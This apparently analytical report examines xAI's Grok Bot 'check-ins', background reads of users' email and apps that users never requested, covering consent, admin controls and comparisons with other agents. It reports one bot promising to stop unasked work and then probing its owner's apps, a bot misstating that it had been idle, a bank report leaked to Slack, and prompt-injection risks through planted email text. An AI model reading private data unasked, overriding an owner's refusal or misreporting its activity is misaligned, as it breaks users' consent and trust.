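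The press also took "always-on" to refer to jobs that somebody had assigned. eWeek described agents that keep running on cloud computers and return when a task is finished or needs approval. MacRumors' *Grok Bot Brings Always-On AI Agents to macOS and iOS* (2026) explained that the agents work in the cloud so that jobs keep running when the laptop is closed. Three weeks later, xAI's announcement for large companies encouraged this reading by telling customers that they "delegate real tasks" to bots that then work around the clock. The two articles are short news items about a beta, so they can't show what users believed in November, but they do show that people who had just read xAI's own description could miss the check-ins entirely.

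NewCore missed them as well. Its staff work on AI agents, and they had to ask support what the requests were. NewCore sells agent security, so it has some reason to exaggerate its surprise, and its account is weaker evidence than one from a customer without that interest. Still, it hardly suggests that the behavior was common knowledge.

In *Grok Bot Ultra users*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a subscriber who had used 99 percent of a weekly allowance in three days asks how others avoid spending heavily on "background checks". If these are the platform's check-ins, at least one customer found out about them from a usage meter. But the subscriber may mean checks that their own routines carry out, in which case the thread is not evidence about xAI's disclosure.

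Advertising is also a weak way to inform users because it reaches buyers, and not every user is a buyer. xAI includes Grok Bot for every member of a Cursor Teams plan, so an employee whose manager chose the plan may never have seen the launch post. That employee would have only the onboarding message to rely on, and it omits the information that the advertising was supposed to supply.

### What users agreed to

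Users make quite a few choices when setting up Grok Bot. debbie.codes' *How to Get Started with Grok Bot*, recorded on the day its writer downloaded the app, describes a first run in which the user picks a color and a role: coding, research and writing, inbox and calendar, or a bit of everything. Copes describes a browser page that asks which Cursor account should authorize the app, followed by a screen for the bot's name and appearance. The apps come next, each with its own login.

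These are deliberate acts, and some of them do express agreement. A person who picks the inbox role and logs in to Gmail has agreed that a bot may open the inbox. But xAI didn't ask users whether they agreed to the check-ins. Neither guide describes a step that offers the check-ins as a choice, and Ubergizmo reports that the onboarding message requires no explicit consent. The only agreement on record is to access, and whether that should be enough for unprompted reading is a separate question.

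xAI does ask about other things. Copes notes that a bot can use the calendar or contacts on a user's phone only after the user has allowed that app, either in the settings or when the bot first asks. Contacts are read-only, so the company already asks permission in a case where the bot can't change anything. When a bot first wants to run a command on the user's own computer, xAI offers four answers, from always to never. And according to Cursor, a bot that belongs to a teammate asks before it uses someone else's accounts.

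The closest comparison is with routines, which users set up themselves. xAI explains that after a user has been away for a long time, Grok Bot may ask whether to keep the routines running, and may pause them if nobody answers. The purpose is to control usage, which is more about money than privacy, but xAI is still willing to treat silence as a reason to stop work the user set up. It describes no such question for check-ins, which the user never set up.

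People can often reasonably be said to agree to software without signing anything, if they notice what it does, find it tolerable and keep using it. But Grok Bot's check-ins leave no record in the chat, so an employee can use it happily for three months without having accepted the check-ins or had a chance to object to them.

An employer could also have agreed on its employees' behalf, and because the company usually owns the mailbox, its agreement might matter more than theirs. But the company would need the same facts, and the official summary doesn't give them. Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* tells administrators that sensitive actions require a user's approval and that team policies govern plugins, network traffic and delegation. An administrator who approved the product on that basis would have had little reason to ask about reads that no user had requested.

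The owner of NewCore's second bot turned down its offers four times. Le Fil IA quotes the bot's reply, in French translation, as a promise not to set the thing up and to stop suggesting recurring checks. The owner had therefore apparently refused recurring checks, which are close to check-ins. Le Fil IA also writes that the owner ordered the bot four times to stop acting on its own initiative, which would cover check-ins exactly. This stronger wording needs some caution because the site's software wrote the summary from an Ars Technica article and nobody read it before publication. The bot's quoted reply also fits a declined offer better. On either version, xAI can't count this owner among the users who agreed.

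## Who can turn the check-ins off

On 5 November 2026, Grok Bot support explained the check-ins to NewCore and said that neither users nor administrators had a setting to stop them. Administrators got one a week later, but employees and individual subscribers still don't seem to have one.

### The switch that appeared on 12 November

On 2 November xAI announced proactive bots as one of the three major improvements in version 1.0. On 12 November, eight days after NewCore's report, an update to the Cursor dashboard added a control called "proactive messages", which Ubergizmo places under bot capabilities. It is on by default, and team administrators can switch it off. Customers therefore had no setting to turn the feature off for the ten days after xAI announced it, and probably for longer if the check-ins are older than version 1.0.

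xAI hasn't said whether NewCore's report prompted the change. One more switch on an existing page is not a large piece of work, and xAI could have planned it already. But a company that had planned it would more naturally have released it with version 1.0, so the timing slightly favors the report as the cause. Press coverage can't have been the reason, because NewCore only published on the 17th, although xAI may have known that publication was coming.

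### Whether the switch stops the reading

The control's name refers only to the messages. If it stopped only the messages, an administrator who switched it off to protect privacy would make things worse, because the platform would still start the turn and the bot would still search Gmail, but the employee would lose the only visible sign that a check-in had happened.

The switch probably stops the whole check-in, not just the message at the end. Ubergizmo writes that administrators can use it "to prevent bots from running independent check-ins". If that is right, the turn never starts, and the reading stops too because the bot does it during the turn. It would also be odd for xAI to pay for a model to search someone's apps and write an offer that the platform then throws away.

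Still, this rests on one sentence in a news report, because xAI's guide for administrators has no entry for the Proactive messages switch. The guide goes through the dashboard control by control, and xAI updated it on the day the switch appeared. It describes two other controls under the same heading, Meetings and Agent Email. With Meetings off, bots can't join or read meetings. With Agent Email off, bots lose their email tools and email routines stop, but existing addresses keep receiving mail. An administrator can't look up whether turning off Proactive messages also stops the "background wakes" that Ubergizmo found alongside check-ins in xAI's own material, or what happens to a check-in that is already running.

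A company with a gateway could find out for itself by switching the control off and watching whether the unprompted requests stop.

### What an administrator gains

The switch matters most to administrators on the Teams plan, because xAI gives them no way to turn Grok Bot off for their team. Before 12 November, an administrator who knew about the check-ins could block particular apps, but blocking Gmail also stops the bot from reading it when an employee asks. The other option was a Team Rule, a standing instruction to every member's bots that members can't remove. A rule against unprompted reading would have left the apps usable, but xAI describes these rules only as guidance for the bot and points administrators to Auto Review for anything involving approval.

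The new proactive messages switch is probably available on both business plans, because Agent Email, which is in the same part of the dashboard, is available on both. xAI normally marks Enterprise-only controls, but it has no entry for this one, so this isn't certain.

A large company might want check-ins for its sales staff but not for human resources. xAI lets Enterprise administrators adjust some settings for a single group, but except for network policy, these adjustments can only give the group more than the whole team has. So the administrator would have to turn check-ins off for everyone and then back on for sales. Even that may be impossible, because the Proactive messages setting isn't among the group settings xAI lists.

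The administrator also has to know that the switch exists. xAI recommends ten measures to administrators of sensitive deployments, including limits on what bots may do on employees' own computers and on who can share a bot. The list doesn't include turning off the check-ins, so an administrator who followed only the list would leave them running.

### Employees and individual subscribers

Employees on a team plan can't use the switch, because only administrators see that page of the dashboard. They can ask an administrator to use it, which may work in a company of ten but not in one of ten thousand. It is also unclear whether employees can see how their administrator has set it. xAI says an employee's own settings show a notice when an administrator forces web traffic through the cloud, but it describes no such notice for proactive messages.

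Individual subscribers have no administrator who can turn the check-ins off for them. xAI updated its page on personal settings on 13 November, the day after the administrators' switch appeared, and listed no control over check-ins there. That omission doesn't settle the question, because xAI's documentation also leaves out the administrators' switch, which does exist. But ten days later Ubergizmo still described the control as one for team administrators. Someone who pays xAI $200 a month for their own use therefore probably can't turn the check-ins off.

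### Why telling the bot to stop does not work

Without a switch, users will naturally try telling the bot to stop, and xAI encourages this. Its guide *Message and collaborate* tells users they can send "Stop now" to end work immediately. For bots that send each other too many messages, xAI admits there is no switch either, and recommends telling them to stop and to remember the rule. If a bot keeps starting new work, xAI advises the user to open its chat and ask it to stop.

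This advice is reasonable for work that the model decides to start. But the platform starts a check-in before the model reads anything, so users can't prevent one by typing in the chat unless xAI has connected the chat to whatever starts the check-ins.

The user also has to send "Stop now" while the bot is working. A check-in doesn't appear in the chat and may be over in seconds, so the user can't tell when to send it.

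An instruction could still change what the bot does after the turn has begun. If the user asks the bot to remember never to open an app without a request, and the platform includes that memory in the check-in, the model might open nothing and end the turn. That would give the user most of what they wanted. But the model would have to put the user's rule ahead of whatever xAI tells it to do during a check-in, and the user couldn't verify that it had, because the chat would look the same either way. The bot that promised to stop offering recurring work then tried its owner's apps, which is discouraging, although its owner doesn't seem to have given it such a specific rule.

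xAI could fix this by letting the bot change the setting when its owner asks. It already does something similar with notifications: on a desktop computer, the user turns a bot's notifications on or off by asking the bot. A request to stop checking in could work the same way, with the bot passing it on to the platform instead of merely promising to comply.

### What a user can do without the switch

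The most dependable option is to disconnect the app. Without a token for Gmail, a check-in can't read Gmail through the connector. All of a user's bots share the connection, so disconnecting it once covers them all. But the bot then can't read Gmail on request either. Someone who wants help with email twice a week would have to reconnect the app each time and remember to disconnect it afterwards.

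The bot may still have access to an app after the user disconnects it. The browser on the bot's cloud computer could still be signed in to the same mailbox, for example. NewCore's evidence doesn't show whether check-ins ever use the browser, but xAI recommends signing it out of accounts the bot no longer needs, and that seems wise here. One of NewCore's bots also tried every app it had ever been connected to, which could include apps its owner had since removed. A cautious user would also revoke Grok Bot's access in the app's own security settings.

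Users can also disable individual tools within a connected app. Someone who wants a bot to create calendar events but not search the calendar can turn off the search tool. This doesn't help someone who wants the bot to search only when asked, because requested searches and background searches use the same tool.

Auto Review, the second model that checks a bot's actions, is a more promising option. Users can write their own rules about which actions need approval, so a user could require approval for every read from a connected app. In principle, a check-in would then have to wait for the user's answer, and the app could stay connected. However, the rule would also interrupt reads the user had just requested. A rule covering only unrequested reads would be much better, but it would work only if Auto Review has information about what started the turn, and xAI doesn't say whether it does.

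xAI describes a pause only for routines, though pausing the bot itself would be the obvious compromise. To quiet a bot without deleting it, the company suggests turning off its notifications or hiding it from the sidebar. Both change what the user sees, but as far as the documentation shows, neither stops the bot from working. Hiding a bot could make matters worse, since its owner would be less likely to notice an offer that revealed a check-in. Deleting the bot should end its check-ins, but the user would lose everything it has learned about the job, and their other bots would continue their own check-ins.

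### Whether the September controls covered check-ins

xAI had already sold large companies a set of controls two months before NewCore's complaint. GadgetBond's *Grok Bot is now available for enterprise customers* (2026) summarized them as access, network and audit controls. On the day of that launch, xAI also published an essay on the product's design, in which xAI listed "work that starts without a prompt" among the things it had designed for. The phrase fits routines as well as check-ins, but the company was clearly thinking about unprompted work while it was selling these controls.

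None of the three types of control governs what starts a turn. Access controls determine which employees have Grok Bot, so an administrator could use them to end the check-ins only by taking away the whole product. Network controls can currently block a connected app, but this blocks every request to it, including those the employee asked for. Audit controls help only afterwards. Action Recording, xAI's optional log, has a category for routine runs, but xAI lists none for check-ins, so an investigator would have to identify check-in calls by ruling out those that came from routines or the user's messages.

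Team-wide instructions, a less prominent control, came closer. According to Cursor's September documentation, Auto Review takes these into account when deciding whether to allow an action. An administrator could have added an instruction to block any read of an employee's mail that the employee hadn't requested. Whether that would have worked depends, again, on what information Auto Review has about how the turn started.

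Enterprise customers now also have inference hooks, a beta feature that sends each model request to a security server of the company's choosing, which can refuse the request before the model runs. This could stop a check-in before the bot has chosen an app to open. But the server would need a way to recognize check-ins, and xAI doesn't mention a label for them. Without one, a company would have to identify them from the content of each request, which is a lot of work to do what an off switch would do.

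Support was therefore right to say on 5 November that administrators had no setting for the check-ins. Enterprise administrators had some blunt ways to prevent the check-ins, but they would first have needed to know about them.

### A quick response that kept the default

The change of 12 November reflects well on xAI in some respects. The company had offered no control over the check-ins, and it added one within eight days of a single customer's report, before any bad publicity. Starting with administrators was also sensible, because one administrator can protect hundreds of mailboxes and companies have the most to lose from an agent that reads widely.

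A critic would point out that on 13 November every customer's check-ins were still on unless an administrator had found and used the new switch. The default matters more than usual because so few people know about the check-ins.

xAI doesn't treat every capability this way. Agent Email is off until an administrator turns it on, and so is the option for managers of a shared bot to lend it their own logins. A defender could answer that those features let a bot send messages or act through somebody else's account, while a check-in only reads. The defender could add that hardly anyone would discover a proactive feature that was off by default. That last point is probably true, but it also means that hardly anyone will discover how to turn the feature off.

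xAI doesn't appear to have gone further since. The company edited its pages on routines and approvals later in November without adding a control over check-ins for individual users, and on 23 November Ubergizmo reported that the setting was still on by default. Extending it shouldn't be very hard. If the platform can skip check-ins for a whole team, it can presumably skip them for one person, and the settings page already has a section for how a user's bots behave.

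## Whether reading without being asked needs separate permission

xAI's rule that a bot asks before it changes anything suggests a simple defense of the check-ins. A read leaves every email, page and calendar entry as it was, so a check-in that only reads has done nothing the user needs to approve. If that is right, it hardly matters that the check-ins are on by default.

In this defense, xAI treats harm and permission as the same thing. A landlord who enters a flat with a spare key, looks around and leaves has damaged nothing, but most tenants would still want to be asked first. So even if reading were harmless, xAI would need to show that the user had already permitted it. Reading also carries some risks that the rule about changes does little to reduce.

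### What linking an app permits

A user who links Gmail could be allowing the assistant to use it only for tasks they assign, or whenever the assistant judges it helpful. Both are reasonable permissions to give, but only the second covers background check-ins.

Linking an account doesn't show whether the user meant to allow the app to read without being asked. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) describes employees clicking Allow on a screen that asks whether a new app may read their mail, see their calendar and open their files, just as they would to connect a mileage tracker. The screen covers what the app can reach, but not when it will look or whether it will wait to be asked. That omission matters little for a mileage tracker, which does one job, but much more for an agent, which can do almost anything with a mailbox.

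The narrow permission still allows a good deal of initiative, because a task can be a standing job. Bowie and Hopkinson explain that xAI's own support team uses a bot called IncidentWatch, which monitors the support queue and alerts the team to spikes in similar tickets. Nobody tells it to open a particular ticket, but the team gave it the job and knows which queue it watches. The narrow permission rules out only looking for work that nobody has assigned.

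Even the broad permission has limits, because a bot judging what would help should consider what its owner has said. NewCore's second bot went looking for work within a day of its owner refusing its offers, which hardly seems a sensible judgment of what that owner would find helpful. Some of the 31 requests therefore look doubtful even on the interpretation that most favors xAI.

If the user hasn't said which permission they meant, a critic would assume the narrow one, because that mistake seems easier to correct. A user who wanted more initiative can ask for it, but one who wanted less may never discover the searches. The forgotten contract example weakens this argument, because a user who never hears about the missing contract doesn't know what they have lost either. Still, if either wrong guess can go unnoticed, xAI has a good reason to ask instead of guessing.

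On both iPhones and Android phones, users can let an app see their location only while they are using it, or all the time. Apple and Google make this a separate choice even though the app and the data are the same in both cases. Location access is a closer precedent than the mail app that fetches messages all night, because people install a mail app so that it will fetch their mail.

### When the inbox holds other people's data

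Suppose a human resources officer links the bot to a work mailbox that contains job applications, sick notes and a complaint about a manager. On Monday the officer asks the bot to arrange interviews with three applicants. Under the narrow permission, the bot reads what those applicants have sent, and the officer could explain the reason to any of them. Under the broad permission, the bot may also open the complaint that night in case there is a reply to draft. The officer might never find out, and would have trouble explaining to the person who complained why the bot had read it.

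That person hasn't agreed to anything under either permission. The *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), from Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, warns that people who write to someone with a linked agent probably don't know that the agent exists or that it could read their messages. The commission, which takes the lead in supervising a number of global technology companies for the whole EU, also regards agents that come into contact with health data as a significant risk, and that would cover the sick notes.

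Family bank accounts raise a similar problem. In NYU's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts*, assistant professor Rosanna Bellini warns that linking a joint or custodial account to ChatGPT can expose a spouse's or child's finances without their consent.

A separate permission for unprompted reading would let the officer decide whether the bot may search the mailbox for tasks, but it wouldn't supply the applicants' agreement. The officer may not have the right to grant such a broad permission, since the mailbox belongs to the employer. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also requires an organization to have a specified purpose for collecting and using personal data. "See whether there is anything useful to offer" is much harder to specify as a purpose than "arrange three interviews", although the Irish regulator has not ruled on check-ins.

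Until xAI offers a choice, employees in this position should assume that linking a mailbox permits Grok Bot to read it without being asked, because that is the default. Some would reasonably decide not to link it.

### How reading alone can cause harm

When a bot reads an email in Gmail, a copy goes to Cursor's servers and into the model's context. If the employer later deletes the email, the copy may remain. eWeek notes that Grok Bots can remember earlier conversations and exchange context with one another, so information from one app could come up again in unrelated work. xAI hasn't said whether bots remember what they read during check-ins. One bot told its owner it had been idle, which suggests that failed reads aren't remembered, but successful ones might be.

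When a user asks the bot to read something, it copies data out of the app just as a background check-in does, but the user gets an answer and knows roughly what the bot opened. A check-in that finds nothing still copies the data, and the user gets nothing in return.

The bot can also disclose what it has read to the wrong people, because an offer of help usually reveals something about the material behind it. For example, a manager might be sharing a screen in a meeting when the bot posts an offer to draft a reply about a colleague's medical leave. The bot has changed nothing and has asked before acting, as xAI says it should, but everyone in the meeting now knows about the leave. The approval rule can't prevent this, because the request for approval itself reveals the information.

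Reading also exposes the bot to prompt injection, which is text planted in an email, document or web page that an agent mistakes for instructions. Anyone who knows an employee's address can email such text to them. A question about one client may only require the bot to read that client's messages, but a check-in may involve opening unread mail from strangers, possibly at an hour when nobody would notice the bot behaving oddly. The approval rule helps somewhat, since a bot tricked into sending something should still have to ask first, but it does less to stop a tricked bot from reading more than it otherwise would. Security researchers have reported that planted text could make xAI's Grok chatbot, a separate product, leak private data, according to *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack*, a summary in the OECD's incident monitor.

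These possible harms are reasons to doubt that reading is harmless, but NewCore's record contains no example of any of them, because the gateway stopped every request.

### The bank report in the company Slack

In October 2026, a Grok Bot put private information in the wrong place. Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, had set up the bot as a personal "CFO" to report to him monthly on his own bank accounts. Heaton reports that the bot had read-only access and that Mac wanted its reports to go only to "My Personal Exec Team", a group chat he shared with his bots. On its first monthly run, the bot posted the report to a channel called "Exec-team" in his company's Slack.

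Mac's head of product messaged him to say he had presumably meant to post the company's bank balance. The post showed Mac's own balance, savings and biggest expenses of the month. Mac then disconnected everything, including his calendars, banking and payments.

The bot could reach the company's Slack because Mac had linked Slack to one of his other bots, and all his bots shared the same connections. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) attributes the leak to the bots sharing one cloud computer. Both explanations fit how Grok Bot works. Mac had given one bot a private job and another bot access to the company's Slack, and the product did not keep the two separate.

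Mac had asked for the report, chosen the accounts and set the schedule, so this was not a check-in, and the bot had permission to read what it read, even in the narrow sense. Its mistake was in choosing where to post. Requiring a separate permission for unprompted reading would not have helped Mac, but giving each bot its own connections probably would have.

The case still counts against the idea that reading is safe. Read-only access prevented the bot from moving Mac's money, but it didn't limit where the bot could repeat what it had learned. The rule about changes didn't protect him either, even though posting to Slack is a write action. Heaton mentions no request for approval, perhaps because posting a report was part of the task Mac had set. A request might not have helped, since someone in a hurry could easily approve a message to "Exec-team" when expecting one to "My Personal Exec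 Team".

A check-in could cause a similar leak if the owner accepted an offer and the bot then sent the result to the wrong channel. Many people have data of this kind that an agent can access. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that banks have detected personal agents operating in customers' accounts.

### How two other assistants handle background work

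ChatGPT Pulse and OpenClaw also work when their users haven't asked for anything. Pulse, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, does research overnight based on the user's chats, memory and feedback, and presents the results as cards the next day. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. At scheduled times, called heartbeats, it starts a turn without a message from the user, much as xAI's platform does in a check-in.

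The table is based on OpenAI's launch announcement for Pulse and OpenClaw's documentation from early 2026. Both products change quickly, so the details may be out of date.

| | Grok Bot check-ins | ChatGPT Pulse | OpenClaw heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it opt-in? | No | For email and calendar, yes: both connections start off | No, it normally runs every 30 minutes |
| Does it name the apps it reads? | No | Yes, Gmail and Google Calendar | No fixed list, but the user can write a checklist |
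| Does it keep a visible record? | Only an offer, if it makes one | Daily cards with the results, but not a list of searches | A message if something needs attention, and otherwise nothing in the chat |
| Can the user stop it? | Apparently not, though a team administrator can | Yes, the user can switch off the connections in settings | Yes, by setting the interval to zero |

OpenClaw's design partly supports xAI's defense. Its heartbeat is on by default and posts nothing when it finds nothing, so Grok Bot isn't the only bot that works silently. The silence is also reasonable, because few people want a message every half hour saying that all is well.

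The main difference is what the model is told to do when it wakes. OpenClaw's default instruction is to read the user's checklist, follow it strictly, and not infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats. If the checklist file exists but is empty, the software skips the wake. This is close to the narrow permission, since the user lists what to check and the agent checks it. A Grok Bot check-in has no such list, so the model itself looks for something worth offering.

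OpenClaw users also control the computer that runs the schedule. Reza (2026), who tested Grok Bot for a week and recommends it, found it much easier to start than OpenClaw because there was no second computer to set up and maintain. Not needing a second computer is an advantage, and probably a large part of Grok Bot's appeal, but it also means that xAI runs the schedule. A user who wants to change the schedule depends on xAI to provide a setting.

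Pulse is the more awkward comparison for xAI. It is a direct competitor's consumer product that works while the user is asleep, and it is more useful when it can see the user's email. OpenAI still left the email and calendar connections off until the user chose to add them. A defender could reply that Pulse only prepares things to read, while Grok Bot is supposed to find work across a set of business apps. That difference may justify asking the user about more apps, but it doesn't explain why xAI asks about none.

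### What users accept from proactive agents

Research on proactive agents suggests that people like the help more when they can see what the agent is doing. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) had 18 programmers use three versions of a coding assistant: one that waited for prompts, one that offered help unasked, and one that offered help unasked and also showed where it was and what it was working on. The programmers were more efficient with the proactive versions than with the one that waited, but the proactive versions also interrupted their work. Visible signs of the assistant's presence reduced the disruption and gave the programmers a better idea of what it was doing.

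This supports xAI's belief that customers can benefit from unrequested help. It is less favorable to the design of the check-ins, which give the user no sign of the agent until it makes an offer. However, the study was small, and its participants were at their desks watching an agent work on code. They weren't asked how they would feel about an agent that searched their mail at night.

The broad permission also depends on how well a model can judge what its user would welcome. Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Proactive Agent*, using human judgments of whether an offer of help was acceptable. Their best model scored about 66 percent on a measure that penalizes both unwanted offers and missed opportunities. Today's models would probably do better, but a low score matters more for an agent that has to read private material before it can guess.

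An older study of phones is closer to the dispute over check-ins. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, recorded when apps on 36 people's phones used protected data, then asked the owners about some of those occasions. At least 80 percent would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of the requests. The owners had installed these apps themselves and had formally given them permission. People evidently don't regard permission given at installation as covering every later use.

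None of these studies measures how many Grok Bot users would accept check-ins if xAI asked them. Many might well accept, especially those who have given a bot a broad job such as running their inbox, which is arguably permission enough. For a bot linked to an app for one task, the evidence favors asking separately when the user links the app, with "no" as the default. The bot would then make fewer offers of help, but most of the users who missed out would have just declined them.

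### The Irish regulator's request concerned training

NewCore's findings came out within a day of another story about Grok Bot and private data, and the two are easy to confuse. On 16 November 2026, X, the social network in the same group as xAI, confirmed that it had stopped using data collected by Grok Bot to train AI models. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), citing POLITICO, reports that Ireland's regulator had asked it to stop. The regulator was concerned that X had trained models on information the bot had gathered about other people.

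The regulator's statement, published on 4 December, supports the general account but doesn't confirm the part about X. The Data Protection Commission writes that several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools, and have now committed not to. It considers such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. But it names neither X nor Grok Bot, and Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* also describes the companies as unnamed. X's confirmation therefore still rests on POLITICO's reporting. The two accounts also differ slightly, since the regulator refers to plans, while POLITICO reported that X had already used the data.

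The request concerned what X did with data after the bot had collected it, whereas NewCore objects to the bot collecting it unasked. X could comply fully with the request while Grok Bot continued its nightly check-ins, and if xAI ended the check-ins, the question of training on emails that users had asked their bots to read would remain.

The two issues could overlap if a check-in read a message before the suspension, because that message would have been among the data the bot had gathered and might have been available for training. There is no public evidence that this happened, and it can't have happened with NewCore's 31 requests, which returned nothing. Training was already a worry inside the company before the launch. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes engineers at Cursor discovering a potential problem while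 they were developing Grok Bot. The fact that staff investigated does not show that any data was misused.

The regulator also has an older inquiry into the company, which it opened in April 2025 (Data Protection Commission, 2025). That inquiry concerns the use of public posts on X to train the Grok models, not agents or private mail.

Telecompaper notes that the commitments announced in December apply to Europe, so an American employee can't rely on them. They also cover only training. The regulator says that it and its European counterparts will continue to assess other data protection issues that agents raise, but it hasn't said whether reading without being asked is one of them.
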